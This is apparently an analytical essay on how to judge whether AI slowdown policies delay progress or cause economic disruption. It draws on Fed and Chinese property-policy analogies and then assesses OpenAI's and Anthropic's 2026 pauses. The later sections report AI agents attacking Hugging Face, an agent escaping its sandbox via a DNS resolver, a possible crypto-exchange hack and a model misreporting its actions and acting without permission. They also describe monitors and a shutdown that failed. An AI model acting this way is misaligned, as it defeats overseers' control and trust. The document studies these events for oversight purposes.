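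The verdict also depends on when one looks. In late 2024 this seemed a textbook soft landing. By October 2026 inflation was back at 3.8%, according to Cingari's *Inflation May Have Peaked in October*, and it had been above the 2% target for more than five years, according to The Straits Times' *US Fed has ‘work to do’ to lower inflation, Williams says*. Energy prices and tariffs explain part of the new rise, so it doesn't prove that the earlier policy failed. But the Fed had never quite reached its target. Conversable Economist's *Hard and Soft Landings* (2023), which summarises Blinder's paper, notes that his table records whether each episode was a landing at all. Someone judging an AI slowdown should also check whether the policy slowed anything, because if it didn't, that could explain the lack of disruption.

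The Fed began raising rates again in September 2026 and hopes for another soft landing. BNN Bloomberg's *Fed again hoping for a pain-free landing from current U.S. inflation spike* (2026) reports that Thomas Barkin of the Richmond Fed thinks inflation can fall partly because businesses expect it to. Austan Goolsbee of the Chicago Fed replies that a central bank can close the gap only by reducing demand, which also reduces output and employment.

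### China's three red lines

China's attempt to restrain its property developers shows how a policy can reach its immediate target and still end in a hard landing. On 20 August 2020 the central bank and the housing ministry met the largest developers, 12 of them according to Wang and Yan (2025), in *Evergrande and Beyond*, and presented new limits on debt. The government wanted to make the industry less dependent on borrowing and to discourage people from buying homes as a speculation, Fortune (2022) explains. The limits became known as the "three red lines":

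- Liabilities could be at most 70% of assets, leaving out customers' advance payments.
- Net debt, meaning debt minus cash, could be at most 100% of equity.
- Cash had to be at least equal to short-term debt.

The rules took effect in January 2021, and developers had until mid-2023 to comply. A developer that crossed none of the three lines could increase its debt by up to 15% a year. Each line it crossed lowered that limit by five percentage points, so a developer that crossed all three could not increase its debt at all.

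Suppose a developer has assets of 200 billion yuan and liabilities of 170 billion, of which 50 billion is advance payments. Its first ratio is (170 − 50)/(200 − 50), or 80%. Its equity is 30 billion. If it has 60 billion of debt and 20 billion of cash, its net debt is 40 billion, or 133% of equity. If 25 billion of the debt is due within a year, its cash covers only 80% of that. It has crossed all three lines, so it must build up cash by selling flats quickly and buying less land.

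One developer can do this safely, but if all developers do it together, property prices fall. A 10% fall in the value of this developer's assets would reduce its equity from 30 billion to 10 billion yuan and raise its net debt from 133% of equity to 400%, so its attempt to comply would have left it much further from compliance.

At first the policy seemed to be working. Evergrande, one of the largest developers, reported that its borrowings had fallen by a fifth, from about 717 billion yuan at the end of 2020 to 572 billion by June 2021. UBS's *China's three red lines* called the policy a positive development for bond investors and predicted that about a tenth of the developers rated just below investment grade would reach investment grade within three to five years.

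By mid-2021, Evergrande's total liabilities had risen slightly because it owed more to suppliers and builders. Part of its debt had moved to creditors whom the rules affected less, so a judge who looked only at borrowing could have missed this and declared success. By that autumn, the South China Morning Post was reporting weaker home sales and a sharp slowdown in new construction.

Evergrande defaulted in December 2021 with more than $300 billion in liabilities, and dozens of other developers also defaulted. Chinese developers usually sell flats before building them, so many families were already paying mortgages on homes that nobody was finishing. In 2022 some of these families stopped paying. Home sales that August were almost 50% lower than a year earlier, according to RANE's *China’s Real Estate Crisis Risks Creating a Sustained Drag on Economic Growth* (2022).

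BloombergQuint's *What China's Three Red Lines Mean for Property Firms* reports that the government had already turned to supporting growth early that year. The slump continued anyway. Official figures show that construction starts fell from 2.24 billion square metres in 2020 to about 0.74 billion in 2024, a drop of two-thirds. Sales almost halved between 2021 and 2024. China repealed the red lines in January 2026, according to Money Digest's *The Truth Behind China's Over $100 Billion Real Estate Collapse*.

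The red lines were not the only cause, since banks had also tightened mortgage lending in 2021 and pandemic lockdowns hurt sales the following year. The industry was also already fragile. CKGSB's *China’s real estate problem* puts Chinese house prices relative to income at twice the American level, and MacroPolo's *China Property Sector and Evergrande* (2021) describes decades of growth that depended on unsustainable debt and advance sales. On this view, a correction was coming anyway, and waiting would have made it larger. A study described by CUHK Business School supports part of this argument. It found that more indebted developers were more likely to suffer a share price crash and that the red lines had reduced this risk.

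Even if all of that is true, it doesn't excuse how the correction happened. The government probably determined its timing and made it more abrupt by restricting the weakest borrowers just when they most needed to refinance. Someone judging the policy would have learned more from unpaid suppliers and unfinished homes than from the three ratios.

### How much the US economy depends on AI spending

American companies are spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and the equipment in them, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). An abrupt stop would probably hurt the US economy less than this figure suggests, because most of the money goes abroad. Furman, an economist at Harvard, assumes that imports, mainly chips and computers, make up about 75% of the spending the boom has added. Using the Fed's economic model, he estimates that the construction boom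 has raised GDP by only 0.3%. When he includes the accompanying rise in share prices, GDP is about 0.6% higher and unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower.

Barclays, by contrast, attributes about a quarter of US growth over a year to AI investment, according to Sky News Arabia's account of a Wall Street Journal report. Such estimates can be much larger than Furman's if they count the spending without subtracting imports. Furman's approach is better for checking disruption, because cancelling an order for Taiwanese chips mostly reduces output in Taiwan. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports that Taiwan and South Korea are more exposed than the US. A slowdown could therefore sharply disrupt the economies of supplier countries even if the country that imposed it avoids a sharp disruption.

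Share prices are the larger domestic risk. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT appeared. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites an estimate that households spend an extra 2.7 cents a year for each extra dollar of share wealth. At that rate, a $3 trillion loss would reduce spending by about $80 billion, or a quarter of a percent of GDP. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* reports an estimate by Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics that a 20% fall in the S&P 500 would turn a 0.5% boost to growth into a 0.5% drag.

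As a rough estimate, a complete stop would remove about 0.6% of GDP if a quarter of the $840 billion goes to American producers. A 20% fall in share prices would remove another 1%. John Williams of the New York Fed expects the economy to grow by 2.75% in 2027, so growth would fall to a little over 1%, which would be painful but not a recession. Furman reaches a similar conclusion about a more severe case, with a 30% fall in share valuations and no data-centre construction.

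Debt could make the outcome much worse. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh has warned that loan losses could reach $2 trillion if borrowing for data centres grows as he expects and the boom collapses in about two years. He did not predict an imminent collapse. Much of this borrowing now goes through joint ventures, private credit funds and separate financing companies, which makes it hard to know who would bear the losses. The most exposed creditors may not be the obvious ones, as Evergrande's unpaid suppliers showed.

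The rest of the economy may not be able to compensate quickly. Other private investment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and construction outside data centres and power has fallen 13% in a year after adjusting for costs. With inflation at 3.8%, the Fed has less freedom to cut interest rates than it would in a normal downturn, and federal debt above 100% of GDP limits what the government can spend on a rescue. But weaker demand for AI equipment would ease inflation and lower interest rates, which would help housing and other industries that AI has squeezed. Those industries would have time to expand if the slowdown were orderly, though perhaps not if it were abrupt.

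### Whether a slowdown could help the companies

AI companies might be in better financial health if they slowed down. Brown calculates that sustaining their current investment would require about $2 trillion in annual revenue by the early 2030s, which he thinks is very unlikely. If he is right, some of the data centres now planned will never pay for themselves, and a policy that stops companies from building them would prevent a larger loss later. Amodei similarly fears that ordering too much capacity could lead to bankruptcy.

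Companies could also earn more from each model. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train and earns $1 billion a month after running costs. If competition forces the company to replace it after six months, it loses $4 billion. If every company slows down and the model lasts 15 months, it earns $5 billion.

The argument holds only if rivals also slow down, customers keep buying, and the company can adjust its other costs, which may be hard if it has already signed long leases for data centres. Investors may still sell the shares, because they paid for rapid growth. The economist Allison Schrager told CBS News that the American economy had borrowed against the idea that AI would make people rich, and that slowing AI would mean slower growth. Anyone judging the slowdown should therefore look at companies' cash flow separately from their share prices. If cash flow improves while share prices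 fall, investors have lowered their expectations, but the companies may have become safer.

### A disruption check for AI

An evaluator should record the indicators below, and a forecast for each, before a policy begins. The warning levels are examples, and a government would need to choose its own.

| What to watch | Position in late 2026 | Look for the cause if | Count as a sharp disruption if |
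|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | About $840 billion a year on data centres and equipment | Spending is 15% below forecast | Spending is 40% below forecast within six months |
| Data-centre debt | Borrowing is moving to private credit and separate companies | The extra interest that builders pay over government debt rises by two points | Several large builders miss payments, or lenders cut credit to unrelated firms |
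| Share prices | The S&P 500 has risen almost 100% in three years | AI shares fall 20% further than the rest of the market in three months | The whole market falls by 30% and consumer spending also falls |
| Jobs | Unemployment is 4.1% | Unemployment is 0.3 points above forecast | Unemployment is 0.5 points above forecast for three months |
| Service | About a quarter of US businesses use AI | A major model is unavailable for a day, or prices rise by a quarter | Essential users lose service for a week and have no substitute |
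| Safety staff | No public count across companies | Departures double for three months | A fifth of safety staff leave within six months |

Some of these figures may worsen without any policy. Capital Economics already expects data-centre construction to slow somewhat, and the Democrats' gains in the November midterms may add to its cost and delays. If investment would have fallen by 15% anyway and falls by 20% under a slowdown policy, the policy caused only about a quarter of the fall.

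Share prices react to a slowdown within minutes, but they also react to other news. On 23 November 2026 the market rose sharply because Nvidia had reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. Comparing AI shares with the rest of the market removes some of this noise, but not the effect of other news about AI. The same problem affects any reading of investors' response to Anthropic's delay. Unemployment changes more slowly, but a rise is harder to dismiss. In the US, when the three-month average unemployment rate has risen half a percentage point above its lowest level of the past year, a recession has usually begun, though this rule gave a false alarm in 2024.

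A slowdown could still do serious local damage that barely shows in the national unemployment rate. If the AI boom has lowered the rate by 0.3 percentage points, reversing that drop would put roughly half a million people out of work, many of them probably in construction and electrical trades near a few large sites. An evaluator should also track employment near those sites.

How much a slowdown disrupts service depends heavily on the type of policy. A cap on research compute leaves more chips for customers, so service should improve. A restriction on releases or use can suddenly make a model unavailable, as happened when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks. Companies can reduce the disruption by keeping an older model running and giving notice before they withdraw a model. Evaluators should record outages, notice periods, prices and limits on use, and ask hospitals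 and other essential users whether they have a working alternative.

Losing safety staff would undermine the purpose of a slowdown, since most supporters want the extra time for safety research. A company short of revenue might lay off people whose work doesn't earn money, or researchers might leave for an unrestricted rival. In small teams, the number of departures varies widely by chance. A team of 100 that normally loses four people a quarter will lose eight or more about one time in 20, so a single bad quarter is only a reason to investigate further. The evaluator should also check whether new recruits have replaced those who left and whether the team still has enough compute for its experiments.

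Crossing a warning level shouldn't automatically end the policy. If it did, companies would have a reason to announce layoffs or cancel projects to get rid of the policy, and investors might expect the government to give in. It would be better for the government to address the damage directly first. It could lend to solvent builders that are short of cash, or let an idle data centre serve customers while the cap on research remains. If it decides to lift a limit, doing so in stages would reduce the risk of a sudden catch-up.

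Evaluators should keep checking long enough to catch damage that develops slowly. Evergrande defaulted 16 months after the government presented the red lines, and the worst of the slump came later. Evaluators should examine share prices and service from the first week, jobs and borrowing every quarter, and defaults for at least two years after the policy begins.

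## A worked judgement: the company pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI twice stopped part of its training and Anthropic put off starting a new model. All three measures were voluntary and short. They are a hard test of the procedure because most of its tools work best on large effects.

### What OpenAI did

The first pause followed an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI discovered on 20 July. Late that month, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. It announced the pause on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says it used the time to harden its research systems, attack them to find weaknesses and monitor more of its training. After the two weeks, it kept on hold its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many jobs involving Astra, a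 coming model that OpenAI thought might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

The second pause began with another escape. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that this was the first escape OpenAI had reported since announcing its new safeguards.

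OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that OpenAI would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had itself attacked the system again. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the stoppage lasted 11 days. Some of the work probably stopped for less time, because OpenAI paused other runs only after stopping the first.

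On 28 September OpenAI also scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said was not one of the paused models. According to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI planned to give the same base model more reinforcement learning, so cancelling the release did not end the research behind it.

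### What Anthropic did

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller research projects are continuing. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Amodei accepts they will make up some of the lost time, but by no means all of it.

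Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after training a more capable model, during which it will use the model for safety and security work but not to develop stronger successors. As a third measure, Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards, and it separately limited the internal use of one model during testing, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

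### Whether anyone stated a test

Neither company said how much it expected to slow AI, by what measure or by what date. Both gave conditions for resuming work. OpenAI's September condition was the clearest, because an outsider with access could check whether the gap was closed. In August, OpenAI's Amelia Glaese said training would wait for as long as it took to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, and it alone decides whether it is satisfied. That condition is about as vague as the "some resolution" biologists asked for in 1974.

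A judge therefore has to supply the criteria for success. The first is delay, but judging the pauses on delay alone would be unfair, because both companies said they wanted the time for safety work.

### Which measure and which baseline

OpenAI's log-perplexity figures are the most detailed public record of its progress. Pachocki published them in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), partly to help with future pacing. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. On the newer trend, an 11-day halt would leave log-perplexity only about 0.005 higher than without the halt.

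This measure fits neither pause well. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which OpenAI stopped in the summer. The September pause may also have left pretraining running, since OpenAI's wording seems to cover only work in which models use tools.

The dates are another problem, because the graph by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham places each model at its release date. Axios's *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August because of its possible cyber capabilities. A delay like this makes pretraining look slower on the graph than it was.

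OpenAI's internal capability index would be a better measure for judging the summer pause. It has been rising by 16.4 points a year, so two weeks of progress is about 0.6 of a point.

The best measure for Anthropic is its own capability index, including internal models. METR's estimates of the company's recent acceleration, based on that index, range from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold. Before choosing one of these estimates as a baseline, a judge should ask whether Anthropic would have started pretraining in November without the delay. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggests that the company might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next few weeks on post-training anyway, in which case the delay changed little.

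Anthropic's records could show whether a run was really due to start in November, since the company should have reserved hardware for it in the summer or early autumn. The new waiting period likewise adds nothing if Anthropic already spent about two weeks testing each new model before researchers could use it.

### How large an effect to expect

A complete halt delays later progress by at most its own length, so OpenAI's summer pause caused a delay of at most 14 days, and the September pause at most 11. The real delays were probably shorter. If half of OpenAI's progress came from the work it stopped in the summer, the two-week pause delayed it by about a week. The hold on the largest run could have caused a longer delay, but OpenAI gave no end date for it.

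For Anthropic, Lifland estimates a median delay of two to three days from the pretraining measure, and about four weeks to the later of his two milestones if the 14-day wait lasts throughout the transition. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both may be right, because Amodei is describing when one training run starts, while Lifland is estimating when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland's estimate of two to three days also covers only the postponed run, not any effect of moving researchers to other work.

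The table below shows how hard such delays are to detect, using the 3.6-month doubling time and the scatter of 0.7 doublings from the earlier example. It assumes the evaluator knows exactly what would have happened without the measure.

| Measure | Delay assumed | Time horizon shorter by | Models needed for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause | 14 days (upper limit) | 8% | About 230 |
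| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days (upper limit) | 7% | About 380 |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | 2.5 days | 2% | More than 7,000 |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it lasts | 4 weeks | 16% | About 60 |

At one model a month, even the easiest case would take about five years. So rapid progress in November doesn't show that OpenAI's pauses failed, and a weak model next spring wouldn't show that Anthropic's delay worked. Company records are the only practical way to estimate the effect.

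### Whether rivals or smaller experiments filled the gap

OpenAI's rivals did not stop when it did. According to Axios, Anthropic said in August that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report. TechRadar's *'Here's another few Flash models'* reports that by 8 September, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 were available, while Google's customers were still waiting for a comparable model.

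Google caught up with the release schedule soon afterwards. On 23 September, during OpenAI's second pause, the head of its DeepMind division said Gemini 4 was close to release, according to The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the release of Gemini 4 Argon in October, followed by Carbon on 10 November, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November.

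Gemini 4 was nearly ready three days after the escape that led to OpenAI's pause, so Google must have done most of the work before the escape. Google's releases show that it kept going, which is enough to limit the pause's effect on the frontier, but not that it sped up because of the pause.

OpenAI may not have been in the lead. Mowshowitz thought in late September that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had a clear lead among the most capable public models. If Anthropic's internal models were ahead too, OpenAI's 11-day pause delayed its own models but not the frontier.

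Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic use its lead to reciprocate by releasing no new Opus or Mythos model until about the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded its own models or somebody else caught up. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later, 50 days after it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra. The cancellation therefore delayed OpenAI's next flagship upgrade by about seven weeks, longer than either training pause, but it affected customers more than research.

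Smaller experiments probably made up some of the lost time in every case. OpenAI used some of its smaller runs in August to test safeguards and gather evidence about alignment before starting the largest run, so they partly served the purpose of the pause. Anthropic may lose little time if the chips meant for pretraining are running post-training until January, but it will lose more if they are running safety experiments or serving customers.

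It is too early to say how rivals will respond to Anthropic's delay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that the September pause had been a real competitive disadvantage. They proposed limits on capability that would rise as safety improves. Such limits could eventually slow several companies together, but they are only a proposal, so rivals can still use these six weeks to catch up.

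### Whether anything was disrupted

The training pauses seem to have caused customers little trouble. OpenAI kept working on its products, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company would not charge customers for the extra monitoring. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the Hugging Face attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a small sum for a company of this size. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic's current models remain available. But Amodei acknowledged that the setbacks in launching models had led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

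Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, to $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is poor evidence that investors like slower AI, because Anthropic had been listed for only 11 days and its shares were already volatile. According to Scripps News, the company was worth $2 trillion at one point on its first day of trading and about $1.3 trillion later, so it had lost roughly a third of its value before the announcement.

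Investors may have thought the delay was too short to matter, or expected the law Amodei proposed to favour established companies. They may also have been reacting to something else.

The pauses also show no sign of driving away safety staff in large numbers. UA.News reports that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. One resignation is far below any reasonable warning level, and he objected that the companies were going too fast.

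### What OpenAI did with the time

OpenAI made substantial changes over the summer. It isolated risky jobs more strictly, cut more of them off from the internet and began using its own models to test the barriers. New detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it covers. It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which fits its stated purpose.

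The September escape tested these changes, and they failed in an important respect. NDTV Profit reported that the monitoring raised an alert, but an automatic shutdown didn't work and staff took two and a half hours to stop the agent by hand. OpenAI's August rules gave staff 30 minutes to show that a top-priority alert was false, after which they were expected to stop the activity. If this alert had top priority, staff took five times as long as the rules allowed. OpenAI had used the summer pause for its stated purpose but had not completed the work.

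The full extent of the September failure is uncertain. According to Kahn, the research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may also have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

After the escape, OpenAI added two layers of network blocking and limited web requests to approved sites. By 18 November it was training frontier models without live internet access and having teams of its strongest models try to break out, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A new control system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but staff could still lose hours deciding whether to give that order.

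These measures address the gap that OpenAI said it would close. Most of the evidence that they work comes from OpenAI, but METR may soon provide some from outside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. If this is the run that OpenAI held back in August, METR may also be able to tell how long OpenAI delayed it.

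### What Anthropic has done so far

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that most of the first group came from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models. These transfers are the strongest public evidence that the delay is serious, because they take away some of the people who would otherwise be making Anthropic's models more capable, and colleagues would notice if the transfers weren't real.

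The company has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It is replacing outside software with its own and improving its training data and practice tasks. To interpret the number of fixes, an evaluator would need to know how serious the problems were, how many remain and how many Anthropic fixed before November. Amodei says AI tools are uncovering problems on this scale across the industry, so Anthropic might have found many of them without delaying anything.

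The transfers and restricted clusters fit the aims of better alignment and better protection against theft, but they don't yet show that Anthropic has achieved either.

### How supporters and critics read the pauses

Supporters point to what the companies gave up. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra and being open about it, although Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. If Altman is right, OpenAI would have made the same choice even if it had no wish to slow AI. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, said Anthropic gave up a lot by transferring staff and noted that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems. That would make it easier for Anthropic to slow down without losing its position. Another commenter, Jacob Young, expected someone to blow the whistle if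 Anthropic were secretly racing ahead.

Lifland considers the steps useful but much too small. He thinks making the risk very low will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so will probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the US is serious. He still values the 14-day wait as practice. Mowshowitz, reviewing Amodei's second essay, also supports many of the proposals but thinks even the best current safety practices are badly inadequate. He adds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given outside evaluators the same full access as an employee, which makes all these claims harder to check.

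Others suspect commercial motives. UA.News notes that this was Amodei's first major essay since Anthropic went public, and that David Sacks had accused the company in 2025 of using fear to get rules that suit it. In October, the leak of a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress gave critics another argument. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulation slowly and out of public view, while the AI debate is public.

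The cynical charge fits the proposed law better than the delay, because the delay binds only Anthropic and gives its rivals a chance to gain on it. A delay could still be good advertising if Anthropic gave up almost nothing for it, so Archimedes's suggestion about the training schedule matters. Evidence that Anthropic gave up a real plan to start training in November would count heavily against the charge, whatever its executives hoped to gain.

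### What would change the verdict on Anthropic

The first evidence could come soon after Anthropic's quiet period ends on 14 December, if the company publishes pretraining figures like OpenAI's. By the end of January, an evaluator should know whether pretraining has begun and which standards Anthropic says it has met. If Anthropic extends its pause because it has missed a specific standard, that would be good evidence that the standard matters. Starting pretraining in January without any published evidence of better safeguards would count against that conclusion.

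By the end of March, outside evaluators could report whether Anthropic had reserved chips for a November run and how it used them instead. The estimated delay should fall to about zero if they find no such reservations, and rise if they find that most of the chips went to safety work or customers.

The delayed model might be ready for testing around July 2027, assuming four months of pretraining and two of post-training. Its score could reveal a large surprise but not a delay of a few days. By then, the dates when researchers gained access to several new models should show whether Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait. Evaluators should also check whether the transferred staff are still working on safety.

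The hold on releases needs a separate check. If Anthropic makes one of the postponed models generally available in December, the hold will have been trivial. If the models are still unreleased at the end of March but staff are using them internally, Anthropic will have slowed deployment much more than research.

None of the measures has caused a sharp disruption so far. This conclusion deserves high confidence for OpenAI's pauses and moderate for Anthropic's. All the verdicts on Anthropic are provisional as of early December 2026.

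| Measure | Effect on the pace of AI | Confidence | Use of the time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week summer pause | Delayed OpenAI by two weeks at most, with little effect on the frontier | Moderate | Served its purpose but left a serious gap | High |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest run | Possibly the longest delay, but its length is not public | Low | Smaller runs tested safeguards first | Low |
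| OpenAI's September pause | Delayed OpenAI by 11 days at most, and the frontier by less or not at all | Moderate | Addressed the known gap, mostly on OpenAI's own evidence | Moderate |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Probably days, or nothing if no run was due in November | Low | Staff transfers and security work fit the stated aims | Moderate |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Negligible so far, but perhaps weeks if it lasts | Low | Too early to judge | — |
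| Anthropic's hold on releases | Slows public access, with no clear effect on research | Moderate | Too early to judge | — |
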